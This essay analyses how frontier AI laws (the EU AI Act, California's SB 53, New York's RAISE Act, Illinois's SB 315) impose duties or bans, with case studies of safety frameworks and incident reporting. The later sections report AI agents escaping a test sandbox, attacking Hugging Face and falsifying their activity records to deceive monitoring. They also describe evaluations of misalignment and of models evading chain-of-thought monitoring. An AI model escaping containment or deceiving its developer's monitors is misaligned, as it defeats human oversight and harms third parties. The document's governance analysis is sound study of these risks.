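# Affirmative Duties and Prohibitions in the Regulation of Frontier AI

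## How a law can require action or forbid it

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing systems, so what counts as frontier AI changes with every strong release. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of companies building such systems in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of a system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

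Lawmakers in Europe and several US states have begun to regulate frontier AI developers. A law can require a developer to act, for instance to test a model or admit an auditor, or it can forbid conduct, such as a particular use of AI or the release of a model. Most of the statutes do both, sometimes in a single sentence.

The US state laws target catastrophic risk, which California, New York and Illinois define in the same way. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian statute, gives the definition. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the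 control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by a Washington think tank, finds that the EU also counts violations of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to the environment.

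Four laws recur throughout the subject:

- The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 and applying in stages, bans a list of AI practices and obliges the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.
- California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, obliges large frontier developers to publish a safety framework (a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks) and follow it, to issue a report with each new model and to notify the state of critical safety incidents.
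- New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and again in amended form in March 2026, imposes nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027 with a shorter deadline for incident reports, as the law firm Wiley sets out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
- Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, a step that neither California nor New York had taken, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

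The laws use different thresholds to decide which models and developers they cover. The three state laws cover models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and they put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the EU, the heavier duties start at 10^25 operations, and the European AI Office can also designate smaller models. Those EU duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

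### The test of doing nothing

An affirmative duty is a legal requirement to do something, and a developer it covers breaks it by failing to act. A prohibition, or ban, is a legal requirement not to do something. If a developer can always comply with a rule by doing nothing, the rule is a ban; otherwise, it is an affirmative duty.

A developer can obey a prohibition by doing nothing, but it cannot fulfill a duty to act that way. If a large developer covered by SB 53 sent its staff home and switched off its servers, it would violate no prohibition, but it would still have to review its safety framework at least once a year and report any critical safety incident it discovered to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. This test applies only to developers the law already covers. Anyone can avoid SB 53 by never training a frontier model, but that does not turn its duties into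 prohibitions, just as filing a tax return is still a duty even though a person with no income may not have to file one.

A drafter can phrase any command as a duty or a prohibition, so wording alone does not settle whether a law requires action or forbids it. "Evaluate the model" can become "do not omit to evaluate the model", and "do not release the model" can become "keep the model in-house". The same behaviour satisfies both versions. A developer that does nothing breaks both versions of the first command and obeys both versions of the second. Practising lawyers switch between the two forms without remark. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a law firm's guide for clients, introduces one clause of the Illinois law as a requirement to register with the state, then in the next sentence explains it as a bar on operating in Illinois without a disclosure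 statement on file.

### Evaluate before release

Rules such as "evaluate before release" are harder to classify because a developer can comply by never releasing a model. A quick application of the test would therefore class them as bans, but it would also misclassify every other duty that is triggered by an act. For example, reporting collisions is a duty even though a driver who never has a collision never has to report one.

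Whether a rule is a duty or a ban depends on what it makes unlawful. Suppose a company releases a model it has not evaluated. If the law fines the company for the missing evaluation but the release stays lawful, the rule is a duty attached to release. The release is its trigger, the defined fact that brings the duty into effect, and the company is then in breach until it evaluates the model. If the release itself is unlawful, the rule is a conditional ban, meaning a prohibition that lifts when a stated condition is met, as in the familiar example of licensing schemes. The company can then end its breach by withdrawing the model, without ever evaluating it.

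The two forms differ most clearly when a model fails its evaluation. A company under a duty only to evaluate has complied once it has run the tests, and may release a model that failed them. A conditional ban can make release depend on the result, but a ban on releasing *untested* models still allows the release of a model that was tested and failed. Such a ban protects the public no better than the duty would, except that it is harder to ignore.

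### The test applied to real clauses

The amended RAISE Act contains a clear example of a duty attached to release. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. A large developer that fails to publish faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one, but nothing in the article makes it unlawful to deploy the model without a report. The words "concurrently with" support this reading, since a developer may publish the report at the same moment it releases the model, so the law does not ensure that anyone can inspect it first. SB 53 has a nearly identical clause.

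New York's legislature had first passed a stronger bill. The June 2025 version of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) provided that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct. This was a ban, because a developer could always comply by not deploying the model, and it was conditional, because it applied only while the risk was unreasonable. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists this clause first among the differences between the New York bill and California's.

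The neighbouring subdivision of that bill is harder to classify. Before deploying, a large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it and put safeguards in place. The attorney general could seek an injunction as well as a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation. If a developer was about to deploy without a protocol, a court might have ordered it either to write one or to hold the model back. The first order would have treated the clause as a duty and the second as a conditional ban, and the text does not specify which it was. No court had to decide, because the amendment of March 2026 repealed the whole article. The replacement does not ban unreasonably risky deployment, and its section on violations provides for fines but not injunctions.

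The amended act kept a modest conditional ban. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file that gives its owners, addresses and contact persons. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same ban, effective January 2027. The clause is worded as a ban, since a company can comply by staying out of the state. But the penalty fits a duty better, because it is based on the number of days the statement is missing, however many models the company runs. New York's regulator may charge $1,000 a day, which comes to $365,000 a year for a company with revenue above $500 million. Operating without the statement is still a violation in itself, so the clause is a conditional ban, but a company could treat the penalty as a small fee.

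In July 2026 the EU added two practices to the list of bans in Article 5 of the AI Act: AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may not market a system intended to produce such material. That part of the ban applies whatever safeguards the system has, though it allows for consent and for certain lawful purposes. A provider of a general image model comes under the ban only if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of the model and the model lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. For systems not intended for such material, the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) words the ban as a duty, describing the provision as "limited to requiring providers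 to implement" safeguards.

A conditional ban can be described as either a prohibition or a duty. For a company that intends to stay in the market, it works like a duty to meet the condition, and the company's engineers will work on refusal training, filters and abuse detection either way. The legal difference matters only if the safeguards cannot be made good enough. In that case, a company with a duty of effort could show that it had tried and keep selling the product, whereas a company under the ban has to withdraw it.

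### Precision, timing and target

Both duties and bans can be written as precise rules or open standards, though discussions of AI law often confuse these two choices. Schuett and colleagues contrast a specific rule, such as a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol, with a high-level principle, which lawyers call a standard, such as a requirement that systems be "safe and secure". Rules are easier to enforce but go out of date sooner, and there is no sharp line between them and standards. Among duties, the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is a rule, while the original bill's call for "appropriate safeguards" was a standard. Among bans, a bar on operating without a filed statement is a rule, and a bar on deployment at "unreasonable risk" is a standard. Someone who objects that bans are rigid is therefore often objecting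 to precise rules, and would have the same complaint about a precise duty.

Duties and bans can each apply before or after harm occurs. A transparency report is due by the day of release, before any harm, while an incident report is usually due after someone has been hurt. The original New York ban would have made a dangerous deployment unlawful from its first day, even if no harm ever followed. The EU's ban on *using* a system to make intimate images, by contrast, will in practice be applied to a user only after the image exists, when the harm has already occurred.

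Laws also differ in what they target. A use-based ban forbids something that a person does with an AI system. A capability-based ban forbids building or releasing a system that can do a stated thing, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The EU's lawmakers avoided a capability-based ban on development, explaining in the preamble that the new prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. A law can also target an outcome, such as the deaths and damages described in the New York bill. Duties can target capabilities too, as when SB 53 requires a developer's safety framework to describe how the company identifies models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have the law apply based on characteristics of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research.

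### Duties of procedure and duties of result

Duties can concern procedure or result, and this distinction matters as much as the one between duties and bans. A duty of procedure requires a developer to carry out a step, such as an assessment, while a duty of result requires it to achieve an outcome, such as keeping a risk below some level.

SB 53 is almost entirely procedural. A large developer must write, implement, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, cybersecurity and the risks of internal use. The statute does not set a limit on acceptable risk. The legislature acknowledges this in its opening findings, which state that it intends to create more transparency and that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025),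 a brief by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treated the lack of a limit as the law's main gap. The group preferred New York's bill, which at the time still required reasonable protections and gave the state recourse against a company that released an unreasonably dangerous model. This is a fair reading of the two texts, though New York has since moved to California's position.

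The EU made a similar change on a smaller subject, staff understanding of AI. According to the preamble of the 2026 regulation, Article 4 of the AI Act had required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI. The new Article 4 requires them to take measures that support this understanding, and explicitly does not require them to guarantee any specific level of it. A company whose staff learn nothing from its training course could well meet the new duty, though it might have failed the old one.

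A duty of result is similar to a ban. The original New York bill required safeguards "to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and, in the next subdivision, forbade deployment at the same level of risk. A developer that had not yet deployed its model could comply with the ban by holding the model back, but after deployment it would have had to work to keep the risk down.

A procedural duty can also partly constrain outcomes, because SB 53 and its counterparts require a large developer to follow its own framework. If the company has written that it will not release a model above a certain capability without certain protections, releasing one without them breaches the statute. In effect, the state enforces a conditional ban that the company wrote. The company may revise the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

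That power to redraft lets a company escape an inconvenient promise, but it also lets the company update an outdated one. Legislatures redraft more slowly. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but it cannot make the changes itself. The EU's bans on intimate images and child abuse material came almost two years after the AI Act entered into force, when the applications they target were already widespread. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill built around training compute. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that drew much of its strength from the computing power it used while answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a threshold based on training compute misses such gains. Does a duty or a ban work better when the technology it regulates changes within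 months?

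## Duties to evaluate models and follow a published safety plan

To deal with the pace of change, California left the technical content of SB 53 to large developers and made their own safety frameworks binding. A California State Assembly committee described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047. The Consumer Technology Association still urged the governor to veto it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

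### What a developer must do under SB 53

The framework duty applies only to companies that exceed both of the statute's thresholds, 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the revenue total includes affiliates' revenue. A company that exceeds only the compute threshold must publish a short report with each model and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a framework.

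A large developer must publish its framework conspicuously on its website. In the copy of the statute that AGORA keeps, the framework has to describe how the company approaches ten things:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
- applying mitigations in the light of those assessments
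- reviewing assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing itself so that all of this happens
- managing risks from in-house use, including a model that gets around oversight

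SB 53 requires a company to explain how it assesses its models and then do what it has explained. The law does not itself order any particular evaluation before release, so the duty to evaluate comes from the company's own document. Read literally, the operative words "describes how" would allow a developer to write that it uses no third parties at all, since that would still describe its approach.

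Besides reviewing its framework every year, the developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The 30 days start when the change is made, so the developer may work under new terms for up to a month before anyone outside sees them. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under the framework, their results, and the role of outside evaluators.

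SB 53 reinforces these duties by prohibiting frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. A developer could obey this ban by staying silent, but the publication duties require large developers to make statements.

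A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a compliant document or makes a forbidden statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. For the smallest company in this class, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so one that misled the public would break the law without facing a fine under that clause.

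### The European duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The article does not specify which tests to run or how much mitigation of the risks is enough.

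The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Companies sign it voluntarily. A signatory can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, while other providers must do so by other means. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a signatory writes a framework, much as in California, but must also assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The signatory has to define risk tiers in advance, decide whether each model's risks are acceptable, and withhold the model if they are not. It also sends the European AI Office a report on the model.

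One company document can serve both regimes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code. In it, OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. It also promises to draw up a remediation plan if it finds that it has departed from its commitments under the Code, but makes no matching promise for California.

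The two regimes differ most in how they treat a weak plan. A Californian developer that writes a weak framework and follows it has complied with the framework duty. A European provider that does the same may still have broken Article 55, because its testing fell short of the state of the art or its mitigations left a serious risk in place. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can therefore challenge the substance of a plan as well as a provider's failure to follow it. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

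The AI Office has held these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and four months is little time to resolve a contested case. How strictly the office will interpret "state of the art" is still unclear. For now, the European duty is stronger than the Californian one as written, but its effect in practice depends on a regulator with little experience enforcing it.

### A plan whose terms the company chooses

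SB 53 relies on frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it because they hold much of the technical expertise, as Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims. Scholars call this management-based regulation, in which the state requires a firm to plan for its risks but does not prescribe the measures.

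The great advantage of requiring developers to follow a published safety plan is that the plan's content can change without new legislation. OpenAI's framework has a tier for models that can reliably escape detection, including by people or software reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A legislature drafting a statute in early 2024 would probably not have thought to include such a tier. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, both revised since the company's previous report in February. A statute containing the earlier thresholds would have needed two amendments in six months.

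The same freedom lets a company choose weak or vague terms, and OpenAI's document contains both concrete and vague promises. Its top tier for cyber offence is fairly concrete, and an evaluator could test for it. A model reaches that tier if, with tools, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. By contrast, OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers, apart from the part on self-improvement, as exploratory and liable to evolve substantially. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation. It estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it "may" seek input from outside experts.

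OpenAI's most important commitment in the framework is not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it first adds sufficient mitigations. SB 53 makes self-written conditional bans like this one enforceable. But the framework does not define an acceptable level, and OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a tier. To prove a breach, the attorney general would in practice need evidence that OpenAI had judged a risk unacceptable and released the model anyway.

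The duty to follow a published plan also creates a perverse incentive to write a vague one. A company can be fined for omitting a specific safeguard it promised, but a breach is much harder to prove if it promised only "appropriate" safeguards. A cautious lawyer will therefore make a framework vaguer, even if the company's engineers intend to do everything in the first draft. The European Code encourages more specific frameworks because it requires risk tiers, and OpenAI uses one text for both the EU and California. That text covers harmful manipulation, which falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

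### The allegations against OpenAI

The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its safety plan came in February 2026, the second month SB 53 applied. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, an older safety plan. At that level, the plan called for safeguards against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

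OpenAI replied that its plan required the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company conceded that the plan's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report that accompanied the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, which its internal experts then confirmed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the same documents. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have resolved any doubt before the release.

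The wording could support either side, but the timing of the clarification is a problem for the law. OpenAI offered its interpretation in the release documents for the model to which the commitment applied, rather than amending its plan and publicly justifying the change. If a court accepted that, a company could narrow a promise as soon as it became inconvenient, without ever filing an amendment.

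By September OpenAI had designated a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* published in May, as its framework under SB 53, while keeping the Preparedness Framework alongside it. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, the Midas Project now alleged at least three violations during the year. OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6, previewed in June and fully released in July, or for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The system cards, the reports that accompany each model, had no sections corresponding to the framework's four risk categories.

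They did contain evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, in which Astra reached "critical", the highest level for cyber risk. But the Midas Project pointed out that this older plan includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It explained that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document set out how its practices align with particular legal requirements.

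The framework's wording gives OpenAI some defense. OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details" of its assessments, which need not include the tier, so it may have assigned tiers without publishing them. However, SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results with each model, and a model that evades its developer's control falls within the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI states in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If it did so for Astra, it should have published a summary, and if it did not, its compliance with its own framework is in doubt. The September allegation therefore looks stronger than the one from February, which depended on how to read a single condition.

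No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known in either case. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. OpenAI had admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that the company had publicly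 disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law broadly prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, with a penalty of $2,500 per violation. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

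The framework might have been of limited use to the state anyway. OpenAI wrote it to cover externally deployed models and, only "in some cases", models used internally, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute. But in its most serious action yet over the testing of frontier models, California turned first to old, general laws that no developer helped draft.

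### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City has a longer record with a duty that leaves much to the company's judgement. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which regulates automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for race and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer initially decides whether its own tool does.

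In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents, using what a job applicant could find. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, since some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider could not tell these employers from those ignoring the law, a condition the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. A ratio below that, meaning one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's, is the usual rule of thumb for suspecting discrimination. Employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish.

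That was the situation in the law's first year. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced it. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Even a successful case would have cost an employer little, since the maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

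SB 53 avoids the worst of these problems. Its thresholds are numerical, and only a handful of companies exceed them, none of which could plausibly decide that the law doesn't apply to it. The law also protects employees who report violations, and they can give the state information that New York's job applicants could not. But a missing disclosure is still ambiguous. When a system card lacks a risk tier, an outsider cannot tell whether the company skipped the assessment, withheld the result, or judged a tier impracticable, and only the attorney general can force the company to answer.

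### What a risk assessment can establish

Even a company that follows its plan exactly may learn less from its evaluations than the law assumes. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes far more than the summaries SB 53 requires, including a 186-page report in August 2026. The report's argument about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document on ai.rud.is.

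METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

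The reason behind a "low" rating matters for a legal duty. A rating based on proven safeguards might hold for the next model too, but one based on limited capability becomes outdated as soon as capability grows. A developer that reviews its assessments yearly could easily be relying on one that no longer describes its models. Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for automated AI research had saturated by August, as ai.rud.is noted, meaning that the models scored too high for the results to show their limits.

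METR has twice challenged Anthropic's assessment of that risk. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the August report, METR had extensive access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company and a well-informed reviewer can therefore agree about the present danger but disagree about whether models have crossed a threshold in the safety plan. Under SB 53, that disagreement could decide whether the company has broken the law.

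The October review was more limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SB 53 permits such redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided the developer describes and justifies them as far as those concerns allow and keeps the full text for five years. Citizens and watchdogs who read only the published report may therefore be too reassured, even when the company has broken no rule.

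Required assessments produce useful admissions. While preparing the August report, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, an automated filter that screens for dangerous requests, had a gap that nobody at the company noticed for eleven months. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a policy blueprint from OpenAI, argues that severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist, including metrics for loss of control. A legislature can require a company to run the best available test, but if that test cannot detect the danger, the company will have complied without anyone knowing whether the model is safe.

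## Duties to disclose risks and report incidents

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, so it doesn't depend on a test that could have predicted the danger. California's legislature found in SB 53 that timely reports are essential for public authorities to learn of emerging risks. Ziosi describes the underlying problem as an evidence dilemma, in which regulating AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Disclosure duties are meant to produce the evidence in the meantime.

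Besides the report that accompanies each new model, SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Because the duty covers only the assessments a developer has decided to make, the developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its in-house risks less thoroughly, as the legal research organisation LawAI points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A duty to report incidents leaves the developer less choice, if the law defines the incidents well.

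### The four parts of a reporting duty

A working duty to report incidents specifies which company must report, what triggers a report, the deadline, and the consequence for not reporting. The two state laws match on the first two but set different deadlines and fines. The European duty differs from both state laws on all four.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Article 55(1)(c), EU AI Act |
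|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | California's definition | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Consequence | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, for large developers | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

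California's reporting duty applies only when an incident involves one of the developer's frontier models, meaning one trained with more compute than the law's threshold. LawAI notes that public data does not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion exceeded that threshold. A company covered by the law could therefore have a serious incident that falls outside the duty because a smaller model caused it. This gap will grow as more efficient training gives smaller models the abilities of today's largest ones.

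Reporting deadlines matter less than they seem to, because in California the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. A 72-hour limit would have made no difference during those days. The rule also perversely gives companies with poor monitoring more time than those with good monitoring. LawAI proposes correcting this with a separate duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

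Even a report filed on time under SB 53 may contain little. The state need only ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved in-house use. Amended reports are optional, and the statute does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation. The office may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the statute does not provide for warning another developer whose systems have the same flaw. The public will see only an anonymised and aggregated yearly summary, starting in January 2027.

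The state can fine a company for concealing an incident only if somebody else reveals it. SB 53 lets members of the public file reports, so a victim such as Hugging Face could alert the state. But when a model gets around its developer's controls without involving anyone else's computers, the only witnesses are likely to be the developer's own staff.

### Triggers that wait for harm

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, which AGORA reproduces from the statute:

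- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

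Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is hurt. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explains that the other three fit this technology poorly because a developer may see the dangerous event, such as the theft of its model's weights, but not the harm that follows outside its systems. If a foreign state stole a model and used it quietly, the developer would know of the theft at once but might never learn that the resulting harm had made it reportable.

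The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had described reportable incidents more broadly in a press release, giving "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples. Later amendments added the requirement of death or bodily injury, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The definition in the statute's chapter on whistleblowers is slightly wider. It also covers theft of weights that leads to property damage, but loss of control still counts only if there is a death or an injury.

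New York's final text adopts California's definition, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes. The RAISE Act's shorter deadline will therefore apply to the same small set of events.

### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had been testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

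California's law did not require OpenAI to report the hack to the state. At a State Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

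The intrusion was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it fell outside that clause because the clause requires a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", and nobody is known to have been hurt. The clause on model weights also requires an injury, and there is no public sign that anyone took or altered a frontier model's weights.

The incident falls outside the clause on catastrophic risk because the potential harm was too small. The definition of catastrophic risk covers this kind of conduct, an unsupervised cyberattack, but only when the risk is of harm above the statute's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The statute also does not treat lost equity value as property damage, so a collapse in the victim's valuation would not have counted.

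The clause on deception is harder to dismiss because some of the agents falsified their own activity records, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. SB 53 excludes deception of the developer only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore interprets the exclusion too broadly when it applies it to OpenAI's evaluation.

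If the exclusion does not apply, the answer depends on whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and did limited damage. A critic could reply that the legislature meant to cover exactly this kind of case, in which hundreds of agents coordinate an attack and hide it from their developer. LawAI thinks no developer can make this judgment with confidence. Snow's conclusion is therefore secure for three of the clauses but debatable for the fourth, and a company that is unsure has little reason to decide against itself.

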